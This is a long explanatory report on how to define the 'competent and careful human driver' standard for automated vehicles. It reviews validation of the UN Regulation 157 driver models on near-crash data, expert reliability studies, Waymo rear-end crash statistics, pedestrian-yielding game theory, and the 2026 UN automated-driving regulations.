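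School buses would be a good place to start. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras that film any vehicle passing its stop arms, whether a person or a computer is driving. If school districts also counted the vehicles that stopped, they could publish violations per thousand encounters for human-driven and automated vehicles.

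## How reliable is expert judgement about driving?

A count of school bus violations would show how people drive, but somebody would still have to decide what is acceptable. Supporters of expert standards trust specialists to decide because specialists can recognise a bad habit even when most drivers share it. Researchers have compared expert judgements with what drivers did in real emergencies, with other experts' judgements, and with later crashes, and the results are mixed.

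### The UN's simulated drivers in real near-crashes

The experts who wrote UN Regulation No. 157 turned their idea of a competent and careful driver into two computer models, the emergency braker and the anticipating driver. The anticipating driver's designers had tested both models on everyday motorway traffic. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested them on near-crashes instead.

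The near-crashes came from a US project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving. In each one, a slower car moved abruptly into the volunteer's lane, forcing the volunteer to brake suddenly. An earlier student project had reviewed 209 of 685 candidate events, as many as its resources allowed, and Olleja and colleagues kept 38 of them. They excluded, among other events, those in which the driver was distracted or swerved instead of braking, because the models are always attentive and can only brake.

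Olleja and colleagues reconstructed how both cars had moved, removed the volunteer's braking and had each model take over, while the other car repeated its recorded path. With neither the volunteer nor a model braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| Compared with the real driver | Emergency braker | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 events | 10 events |
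| Braked later and crashed | 3 events | None |
| Didn't brake (no crash) | 4 events | None |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

None of the real drivers crashed in the 38 events, so a regulator who relied on the emergency braker would excuse an automated vehicle for three crashes that ordinary people prevented.

All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The emergency braker starts to respond only when the other car has drifted 0.375 metres, and then takes another 1.15 seconds to apply the brakes, however urgent the situation. With the lane and car widths used earlier, a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second is 0.1 metres over the line when the brakes come on, while one moving at 1.5 metres per second is 1.25 metres over it.

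The half-second delay may be slightly overstated. Olleja and colleagues timed the human response from the moment the car was slowing at 0.2 m/s², which can happen when a driver merely lifts off the accelerator. Some of the difference could be the time people took to move their foot to the brake, though that wouldn't explain the crashes.

Choosing near-crashes might also have flattered the humans, because drivers who failed to avoid a crash were left out. But only three of the 685 candidates were crashes. Even if all three had been serious enough to include, people would have crashed in about 2% of comparable events, against 8% for the emergency braker. (With so few events, the model's true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 21%.)

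It is harder to say how good these drivers were. Two-thirds were under 35, and young drivers tend to notice hazards later. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) argued in a preprint of *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that these drivers were probably average or worse, so a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier. The published version drops that conclusion and adds that the project found events partly by looking for hard braking, which may have excluded some risky drivers who never noticed the danger.

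The anticipating driver can brake too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. If a car drifts slightly within its lane and then swerves out a second or two later, the anticipating driver may already have slowed down at the first drift and so avoid a crash that a careful person couldn't. The regulator would then class that crash as preventable.

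Whether that is a fault depends on the model's purpose. The model describes human drivers poorly, but a government could still decide to require that much caution from a machine. The government should then say that it chose this standard, rather than claim that a competent and careful human would be that cautious.

### Engineers rating the same hazards

In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested whether experts agree with one another. They asked 12 vehicle safety specialists to rate two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking unintentionally. Rating failures like these takes a similar judgement of danger to rating driving habits.

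The specialists graded how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure) and how easily somebody could avoid the harm (controllability). A table in ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle safety, converts the three grades into an overall level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, while levels A to D require increasingly rigorous development.

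Three groups of four people rated both hazards in four rounds. Some people changed groups before the second and fourth rounds. Before the third round, the researchers gave the groups rules for grading severity and controllability from measurements such as speed and distance.

| Round | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Unintended braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without rules | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
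| 2, without rules | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3, with rules | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4, with rules | Still no agreement | A, A and A |

The groups agreed about only one hazard, and only in the last round, although Papadimitriou and colleagues summarise this as eventual convergence. One agreement in eight attempts could easily be luck, since groups picking at random from three neighbouring levels would have had about a 61% chance of agreeing fully at least once. Even when the groups agreed, one rated the severity of unintended braking higher than the others did, and reached the same level only because its other grades differed too.

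Even if the experts had fully agreed, they could still have been wrong, because the researchers told them not to question the rules, and some of the rules look wrong. For example, the rules covered a pod that could brake firmly, was travelling below 11 km/h and was more than 6 metres from an obstacle. It got the best controllability grade if it had one to two seconds before impact, but a worse grade if it had more than two. Experts who applied these rules correctly would all have graded a crash as harder to avoid when the pod had more time.

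Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the ratings were accurate. They planned to keep adjusting the rules until the groups agreed completely, which could make the ratings more consistent without making them more accurate. They wrote no rules for exposure because they were sure that other experts would all give it the same grade, but for the pedestrian hazard, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

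One group attributed some of the disagreement to culture, and there is evidence of cultural differences among the public. In *Risk perception*, 800 people from various countries pressed a key when a traffic situation felt risky. Participants from India saw little risk in some hazards that worried people elsewhere, such as a stationary car on a highway. Experts may differ in the same way, which would be a problem for a UN panel writing one rule for dozens of countries.

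### Learners who took the driving test twice

Britain's Transport Research Laboratory has checked how consistent driving examiners' results are. *Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton, 2001) describes a study in which 366 learners took the practical test twice within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiners knew the first result. A single serious or dangerous fault was enough to fail.

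Only 64% of the learners got the same result on both tests. Another 20% failed and then passed, while 16% passed and then failed. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second. Two unrelated tests with the same pass rates would have agreed 52% of the time.

When learners get different results on two driving tests, Baughan and Sexton mostly attribute the difference to the learners. They report that two examiners in the same car agree very closely, but they give no figure, and examiners may take more care when they know a colleague is watching. A learner's driving also varies from day to day. A learner who averages one serious fault per test will make none, and pass, 37% of the time, so even perfect examiners would give that learner the same result twice in only 53% of cases.

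Examiners may judge one drive accurately without learning much about how the person usually drives. A regulator who watches one demonstration of an automated vehicle has the same problem. A vehicle that averages one serious fault in ten drives would pass a single test about 90% of the time. Testers can fix this more easily for vehicles than for learners, because they can send a vehicle round the route a hundred times.

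Baughan and Sexton also checked whether the faults examiners record are related to later crashes. They compared the less serious faults in the test records of about 30,000 new drivers with the crashes those drivers reported in their first six months. Men with more faults didn't report more crashes, and for women the relationship was weak. But people with more faults also drove less, especially at night. After adjusting for this and for age, more faults predicted more crashes. The study covers only people who passed and relies on their own reports, but it is some evidence that examiners can recognise unsafe driving.

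### Do experts see danger better than other people?

Untrained people judge danger fairly well. In *Untrained human observers are reliable judges of traffic conflict dangerousness*, their ratings of filmed near misses matched those of a formal scoring technique. *Why are experts not better in judging the danger of filmed traffic conflicts?* compared untrained people with traffic engineers trained to evaluate road safety. The engineers were no more reliable, and both groups had the same idea of what makes a situation dangerous.

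The engineers also didn't base their ratings on the features they called important. This is a serious problem for written standards, because experts have to name the features that matter when they write a rule. They might recognise a dangerous cut-in on video and still write a rule that doesn't cover it. This may be why the emergency braker responds to a car's position but ignores how fast it moves sideways.

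Driving instructors don't judge driving much better than ordinary drivers do. Austers, Reņģe and Šķilters (2015), in *Driving Instructors are Not Much Better (At Least Sometimes) in Explaining Driving*, asked people in Latvia to rank ten causes of crashes. The 32 instructors ranked speeding higher than drivers with many penalty points did, but their rankings didn't differ significantly from those of drivers without many points. In a second study, instructors and ordinary drivers had similar views on which unwritten rules make roads safer. With only 32 instructors, the first study could have missed small differences. Latvian instructors also need only three years with a licence and a two-month course to qualify.

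Vehicle engineers know things that the public doesn't, such as how quickly brakes build up pressure and how far away a sensor can detect a pedestrian in rain. Their advantage is less clear for questions they can't answer with physics, such as how much room a merging car should leave.

### Self-ratings, outcomes and blame

Many people think they drive better than average, and training doesn't seem to change this. Waylen, Horswill and colleagues (2004), in *Do expert drivers have a reduced illusion of superiority?*, asked police drivers to compare themselves with equally qualified colleagues. These expert drivers overrated themselves about as much as novices did, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. In *Making sense of invulnerability at work* (2003), 54 police drivers described themselves in interviews as highly aware of the hazards other people caused, and played down their own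 part in crashes.

This bias does occur in experts, although these were experts in driving, not in writing standards. It could affect a standard if committee members treated their own driving as the model.

Outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) also affects experts, though the best evidence comes from medicine. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that students rated the same decision as better when it ended well. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave anaesthetists case histories that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

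A crash investigator who knows that a pedestrian died could easily make the same mistake about a driver's choice of speed. The bias can also make a bad decision look acceptable when no harm follows. Tesla's rolling stops caused no known crashes, which made them easy to defend, but a bad decision at a junction usually ends well because nobody happens to be crossing.

People may also blame a machine and a person differently for the same crash. In experiments by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that are difficult for either. But Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the computer less than the human when the two shared control of a car and both made a mistake.

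Both studies tested members of the public, so they don't show whether engineers or investigators have the same bias. If these experts do, a committee might set a longer following gap for automated vehicles simply because a machine's mistakes seem worse than a person's. There may be good reasons for a stricter rule, such as the fact that one software fault can affect thousands of cars, but the committee should have to state them.

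### When manufacturers supply the experts

Eleven of the 12 specialists in Khastgir and colleagues' workshop worked for manufacturers or their suppliers. A product with a higher safety level costs more to develop, partly because it requires more rigorous software testing. Khastgir and colleagues write that the industry is always driven towards lower levels to save money, and that this can make ratings inconsistent. They don't show that anyone in the workshop lowered a rating for that reason.

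The UN's emergency braker raises a similar concern. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no source for the model's values, and that the background comes from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association. The stricter model, the anticipating driver, came from researchers at the European Commission. We would expect this pattern if carmakers had favoured a lenient benchmark, but two models are too few to prove that they did. Carmakers also have a legitimate reason to oppose a benchmark that brakes for cars two lanes away.

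Olleja and colleagues also had industry funding, and Volvo Cars paid for some of Markkula's work. Carmakers have an interest in a lenient benchmark, which the paper's criticism of the anticipating driver supports but its criticism of the emergency braker goes against. Readers can check both conclusions because the paper explains the method and the models' code is public, although the recordings require a licence.

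Excluding manufacturers would deprive a committee of the people who know most about the vehicles. Papadimitriou and colleagues note that outsiders still can't access data from the industry's field tests. A regulator could require manufacturers to share those data and let them argue for particular values, while leaving the decision to people whose employers don't profit from it. The regulator should also publish a source for every number.

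### Better ways to consult experts

The Delphi method makes it harder for a confident speaker to sway a committee. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. In Khastgir and colleagues' workshop, people discussed each rating face to face, and those who changed groups could carry arguments with them. Delphi would have reduced the influence people had on each other, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

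Another method, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, tests experts on questions whose answers are known, but not to the experts. For each question, they give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. For example, a regulator might ask for the average headway on Michigan highways (1.42 seconds) or the share of drivers who stop fully at a stop sign. Experts whose ranges are accurate and reasonably narrow then get more weight on the questions nobody can answer yet.

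Ten questions are enough to expose serious overconfidence. A well-calibrated expert would miss one on average, and would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. An expert who misses five should have little influence on a safety threshold. But the method works only for questions of fact. How many seconds of delay a given risk to a pedestrian is worth has no known answer, so scoring well on factual questions doesn't give an expert special authority to decide it.

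Researchers can also test an expert's threshold on recorded traffic by counting the dangers it misses and the harmless movements it reacts to. If the committee made the emergency braker respond after 0.2 metres of sideways drift instead of 0.375, it would brake 0.35 seconds sooner for a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second, but only 0.12 seconds sooner at 1.5 metres per second. The change would cause more false alarms and hardly help in the fast cut-ins that led to the crashes. Olleja and colleagues suggest making the model respond to sideways speed as well.

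New driver models should routinely be tested this way. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that BERTHA, an EU project, has developed driver models that represent a range of human behaviour. A regulator could test these models on the same 38 near-crashes before relying on them.

### An experiment that could settle it

A larger experiment could test the experts. Researchers would show crashes and near-crashes from several countries to four groups: engineers from industry, independent engineers, driving examiners and ordinary drivers. Each person would mark the moment when a careful driver should have braked and say whether such a driver could have avoided a crash.

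Some experts would see how each event ended, and others would see a video that stopped just before the end. Half would believe that a person was driving and half that a computer was. Comparing their answers would directly measure their outcome bias and blame bias. Showing them a few clips twice would reveal how often they contradict themselves.

The researchers would then compare the answers with what attentive drivers did in the same events and use simulations to check whether braking at the marked moment would have prevented a crash. They would need roughly 460 events, many more than 38, to measure an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. All 685 candidates from the US project would yield only about 125 events if researchers kept the same proportion as before.

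If the independent engineers did clearly better than ordinary drivers, a regulator would have good reason to let them set braking thresholds. Otherwise, the regulator would be safer taking those thresholds from simulations and recordings of attentive drivers, and asking engineers mainly about brakes, tyres and sensors.

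## Does driving differently from humans cause crashes?

People who want automated vehicles to drive like humans often argue that unfamiliar driving causes crashes because other drivers don't expect it. An engineer can calculate how quickly a car will stop, but the driver behind may still hit it if they don't expect it to stop.

A small delay in braking would be enough to cause a crash. Green (2000), in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, estimated that drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. Suppose one car follows another at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) with a headway of 1.42 seconds, and both brake at 7 m/s². If the following driver responds in 1.25 seconds, the car stops 2 metres short of the one in front, but if the driver takes 1.5 seconds, it hits that car at 13 km/h. Wrong expectations also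 contribute to fatal crashes in ordinary traffic. Research cited in *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) identified one driver's false assumption that another would yield as a key factor in those at junctions.

But an unusual manoeuvre can be dangerous for reasons other than its unfamiliarity. A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard even to drivers who have seen it happen before. Unfamiliarity causes the danger only if the manoeuvre would be safe once people had learned to expect it.

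### How often other drivers hit automated vehicles from behind

A car that stops unexpectedly could be hit by the driver behind, so rear-end crashes are the obvious ones to check. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, they make up nearly half of the crashes that injured someone, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Much of this difference arises because Waymo's cars have so few crashes of other kinds, so the share is a poor measure of the risk of a rear-end crash.

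Crash rates are more useful, provided they count the same kinds of crash. Until June 2025, US operators had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, including scrapes that few human drivers would report to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

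| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% (−98% to −63%) |
| Hit by the vehicle behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% (−65% to +3%) |

Across all the operators, only about 20% of rear-end crashes were serious enough to count. If that share also applied to Waymo's driverless cars, including the minor crashes would raise their rate from 0.26 to about 1.3, three times the human rate.

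The 40% reduction is uncertain because it comes from only 13 crashes, and it would disappear if the readers had wrongly dismissed nine others as too minor. The streets also didn't match closely. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

Jang (2026, not the Jang who studied Interstate 24), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared how often automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. This method needs no mileage data, so it could include every operator that reports to NHTSA. In rear-end crashes between two human drivers, the two roles are equally common because one driver always hits the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless vehicles, the automated vehicle hit the one ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it.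 The rates in the table suggest that this is mostly because automated vehicles seldom hit others, rather than because others often hit them.

Waymo's newer figures cover more than five times the distance that Teoh and colleagues studied, but they don't show whether the Waymo car was hit from behind or hit the vehicle ahead. They include 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had 169. In about half of those 169, or 85, the car being counted would have been hit from behind. By Jang's ratio, the Waymo car was hit from behind in about 79 of its 88 crashes. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the same calculation gives about 30 cars hit from behind for Waymo and 29 for human drivers.

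So other drivers seem to hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars. The injury figure depends on an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the human figure would fall from 85 to 57, and Waymo's would be more than a third higher than that. The airbag figure isn't adjusted this way, but it probably has less need to be, because crashes that set off an airbag are harder to ignore.

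If unfamiliar driving were very dangerous, we would expect a much higher number, but it could still have a smaller effect. Some human drivers get hit because they were distracted and braked late, which an attentive computer should do less often. If Waymo's cars only match the human rate, other drivers' surprise at how they drive may be cancelling out part of that advantage.

Jang examined whether abrupt braking might lead others to hit automated vehicles more often, and found no sign of it. Automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of the crashes in which others hit them, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. However, others can hit a car while it is still slowing down, so this comparison could easily miss abrupt braking.

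### What the crash reports describe

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymo cars and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

| What the Waymo car was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
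| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Drivers should expect a car to stop at a red light, but a driver used to rolling through stop signs may expect the car in front to do the same. The article counts crashes at lights and signs together, so we can't tell how many of the 24 happened because a driver expected the car in front to roll through a stop sign.

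A few of the other crashes look more like mistakes by the car. One Waymo car stopped after detecting "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Another started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. In Phoenix, a car braked and changed lanes for a dog before someone hit the car from behind. Many people would have braked for the dog too, though.

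The most dramatic crash happened in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't cleared for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, and four vehicles got round it safely. About two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo car. Two people complained of back pain.

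A crash like that doesn't appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. This is fair to both sides, since police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But the comparison can leave out crashes that automated vehicles cause between other road users.

### Meeting a car with no driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car appeared to drive itself. The study included 67 people who encountered the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. They reported seeing no driver, but managed the encounter smoothly unless the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. An ordinary driver who did that would probably have bothered them too.

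Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) ran a more controlled experiment, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, with 24 pedestrians on a closed road. A person in the driver's seat pretended to drive or read a newspaper while the passenger controlled the car with a joystick. In some trials, the car carried a "self-driving" sign. Neither the smallest gap participants would accept before crossing nor the stress they reported differed significantly between these conditions. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed small differences, and only about half of them believed that the car ever drove itself.

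Markkula and colleagues reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that pedestrians probably interpret automated vehicles much as they do ordinary ones. However, a person was controlling the car in both experiments. The experiments show that an empty seat or a distracted "driver" has little effect, but not how people react when software brakes or hesitates in a way no human would.

Videos of real automated driving are better evidence of that. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) analysed public recordings of Waymo's cars and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving. The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when somebody had yielded to them. If a car halts after another driver has waved it through, that driver can't tell what it will do next, and both may then set off together. The recordings show that such misunderstandings happen, but not how often,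 because people are more likely to post an awkward encounter than an uneventful one.

Jang reports that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. The automated vehicles may have stopped where other drivers didn't expect them to, or they may have stopped in time to soften the impact, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

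### The yielding game

A different worry is that people will understand automated vehicles too well. In Millard-Ball (2016), *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, and the journal article it summarises, a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing play a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to give way. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the game, and each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first and the driver's second. Waiting lowers either one's payoff by 1, and a crash lowers the pedestrian's by 1,000 and the driver's by 100.

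| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | −1,000, −100 | 0, −1 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

The pedestrian does better to cross if the driver will yield and to wait if the driver won't, so the pedestrian has to estimate the chance, q, that the driver won't stop. Crossing has an expected loss of 1,000 × q and waiting has a loss of 1, so it makes sense to cross only if q is below 1 in 1,000. Few people would trust a stranger that much, because human drivers look at their phones and sometimes refuse to give way.

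A vehicle that always yields reduces q to zero, so the pedestrian can cross every time. Carmakers have a strong reason to build such a vehicle because hitting someone could mean enormous legal trouble, according to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's. Millard-Ball's model predicts that pedestrians will be able to "act with impunity", according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time. He thought this could slow the adoption of automated vehicles in cities but also make neighbourhoods better for people on foot.

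Pedestrians can exploit this only if they can recognise an automated vehicle, an assumption that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* highlights. If they can't, and one human driver in ten fails to yield, q is 0.1 times the share of cars with human drivers, so it falls below 1 in 1,000 only when more than 99% of cars are automated. But pedestrians can easily recognise Waymo's cars by the sensors on the roof, so they can exploit this well before automated cars reach that share.

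Stopping distance also limits how far people can take advantage of cars that yield. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out 15 metres ahead, even if it is programmed to yield. Someone who gets used to stepping out in front of robotaxis might also misjudge a human driver.

Some apparent exploitation of automated vehicles is people using a priority they already have. Since 2022, Britain's Highway Code has told drivers to give way to people waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into. When this rule was still a proposal, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, asked whether people would take advantage of automated vehicles that became more deferential as a result. A pedestrian who crosses there in front of a car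 that was bound to stop has done nothing wrong. The car's delay results from the rule, and human drivers avoid that delay mainly by ignoring the rule.

Some evidence suggests that drivers exploit cautious vehicles. *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (2024) describes an experiment in which people cooperated less with vehicles that drove conservatively, especially when the other vehicle was automated and when the situation was a game of chicken. But only people with a moderate driving style cooperated less with automated vehicles than with human drivers. Much of the problem may therefore be timid driving, whether by humans or automated vehicles. The experiment measured choices in a game-like task, so it can't show whether such behaviour leads to crashes.

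### When people want an automated vehicle to go first

Drivers don't necessarily want an automated vehicle to always give way, even if they would benefit. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 British drivers simulated videos of an automated vehicle and a human driver whose paths conflicted at places without signals. The videos differed in who had priority, whether the paths crossed or wove together, and whether the automated vehicle drove aggressively or defensively.

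The participants preferred the automated vehicle to drive assertively when it had priority and to hold back when the human driver had it. If priority was unclear, they generally preferred defensive driving, though they also accepted aggressive driving when paths crossed at low speed.

These answers support following priority rules more than copying ordinary driving. They also count against yielding to everyone. But people were judging videos, and they might feel differently if an automated vehicle with priority didn't yield to them on a real road. People may also find a manoeuvre acceptable even though it is unsafe.

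### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

For years Waymo's cars in San Francisco were known for waiting politely. By late 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive", Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand its service in such a busy city. For example, the cars had learned to cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck blocking the lane, the same choice that Gerdes and Thornton had simulated.

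Waymo also argues that assertive cars are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. The same report describes a Waymo car creeping forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Human drivers do this too, but it has no obvious benefit for the pedestrian.

Other people had mixed reactions. One regular passenger, who had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, told Bindley that Waymo's cars now manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver. A pedestrian was startled when a car started to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket it because California law at the time didn't allow tickets for cars without drivers. One resident had heard of a car rolling through a stop, although Waymo says its cars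 are designed to stop fully.

MotorBiscuit mentions the federal investigation into Waymo's incidents with school buses alongside the company's new, more assertive driving style. Nobody has shown that this style caused the early incidents, and Waymo's recall filing gave a different explanation, though the timing suggests a possible link.

Two versions of Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison of crashes over time. The version online in February 2026 listed 44 rear-end crashes with an injury, 42% fewer than the 76 human drivers would have had. Judging by the expected number, it covered driving up to about September 2025. Subtracting it from the June 2026 figures leaves 44 crashes since then, 53% fewer than the 93 human drivers would have had.

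A difference this size could easily be chance, though it looks like the improvement that advocates of human-like driving would expect. Waymo may also have revised its benchmark between the two versions, and it expanded into new areas and changed other parts of its software. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the new style prevented any rear-end crashes, but there is no sign that assertive driving made them more common.

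### What simulations leave out

Simulations can cover far more traffic than any fleet, and can include a higher share of automated vehicles than any city has yet. Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou simulated connected automated vehicles on a motorway (*Evaluating the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles on motorways*, 2019). Conflicts fell by 12% to 47% when a quarter of the vehicles were automated, and by 90% to 94% when all of them were.

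Sinha and colleagues (2020) were less optimistic in *Comprehensive safety assessment in mixed fleets with connected and automated vehicles*. They found that when automated vehicles joined the traffic, neither the rate nor the severity of crashes involving human-driven vehicles fell as much as expected. The full benefit appeared only once every vehicle was automated.

These results can both be right, because total conflicts can fall while the remaining human drivers are no safer. If a quarter of vehicles are automated and never cause a conflict with the vehicle ahead, and each human driver causes them as often as before, conflicts fall by 25%. That is within the range that Papadoulis and colleagues found, but each human driver is still just as likely to hit someone.

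Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most simulations assume people treat an automated vehicle like any other car. This assumption can determine the result. If unfamiliarity doubled the chance of a conflict whenever a human driver followed an automated vehicle, each human driver would cause 25% more conflicts, and the 25% reduction would shrink to about 6%. If people instead learned to leave automated vehicles more room, the reduction would exceed 25%. A simulation can calculate the effects of either response, but someone first has to find out how people actually respond.

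### How to isolate the effect of unfamiliarity

A field experiment could measure the effect of surprise in a city where automated vehicles are about to start driving. At stop signs, software would randomly choose whether each car pauses for one second or three. The cars would brake the same way in both cases, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of harder braking for the effect of surprise. Half of the cars would have visible sensors and a company name. The rest would look ordinary, with hidden sensors and a person in the driver's seat.

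Researchers would measure how quickly the driver behind responded, the smallest time to collision, and how often that driver had to brake hard. They would repeat the measurements six months later, once local people were used to the cars. Different causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause of the danger | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Long pauses are dangerous in themselves | Long pauses cause more hard braking in both periods |
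| Long pauses are unfamiliar | The extra hard braking fades within six months |
| People react to automation itself | Marked and ordinary-looking cars get different responses, even with the same pause |
| People exploit cautious cars | Drivers cut in front of marked cars more often as they gain experience |

Suppose a short pause makes the driver behind brake hard once in 1,000 stops. A long pause does so twice in 1,000 stops at first, but once in 1,000 after six months. The researchers would need about 160,000 stops with another car behind, half in each period, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. A hundred cars that each made 40 such stops a day could complete the stops for each period in about 20 days. Taking the same measurements in a city where automated vehicles had already driven for years would help to rule out the effects of weather and season.

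Manoeuvres that might hurt someone, such as sudden braking at speed, should be studied in a simulator. Li, Lee and Yang (2023) used one to study what drivers expect from automated and manually driven vehicles (*Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?*). With a simulator, researchers could show people identical braking and change only what they were told about who was driving.

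If the danger faded within six months, a regulator could ask for more human-like stops when a service first starts in a city, and allow longer stops later. Visitors would still be unfamiliar with the cars, so places with many tourists might need the more human-like stops permanently.

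## How governments define a competent and careful driver

The rules that governments wrote in 2026 use the competent and careful human driver as their standard, and mostly leave manufacturers and officials to work out what such a driver would do. A regulator would need a legal basis to ask that automated vehicles make human-like stops for their first six months in a city, but the rules contain few instructions that specific.

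### Two UN texts and when they take effect

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules, voted for two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The two texts have similar requirements and, unlike Regulation No. 157, neither is limited to motorway systems.

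Regulation No. 185 will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date of about a month after the vote for the new rules, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July, but both dates are wrong for Regulation No. 185.

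The global technical regulation needed only the vote to become official, but it doesn't apply in a country until that country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 treaty should start that process after the vote. A country that finds it can't adopt the text has to tell the World Forum why.

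### What the clause requires

Regulation No. 185 requires, "as a general concept", that an automated driving system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The system must also be free from unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The second requirement matters because software can fail in ways that people don't. For example, a car might match a careful driver in every ordinary situation but freeze on a level crossing when it loses its data connection.

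A manufacturer has to use a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, to show that it meets these requirements. For stop signs, the claim might be that the car crosses junctions at least as safely as a careful driver. The argument might be that it always stops, detects cross traffic and waits for a long enough gap. Evidence would come from simulations, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. The manufacturer also needs audited procedures for finding and fixing dangers, known as a safety management system. After approval, it must keep monitoring its vehicles and report serious events.

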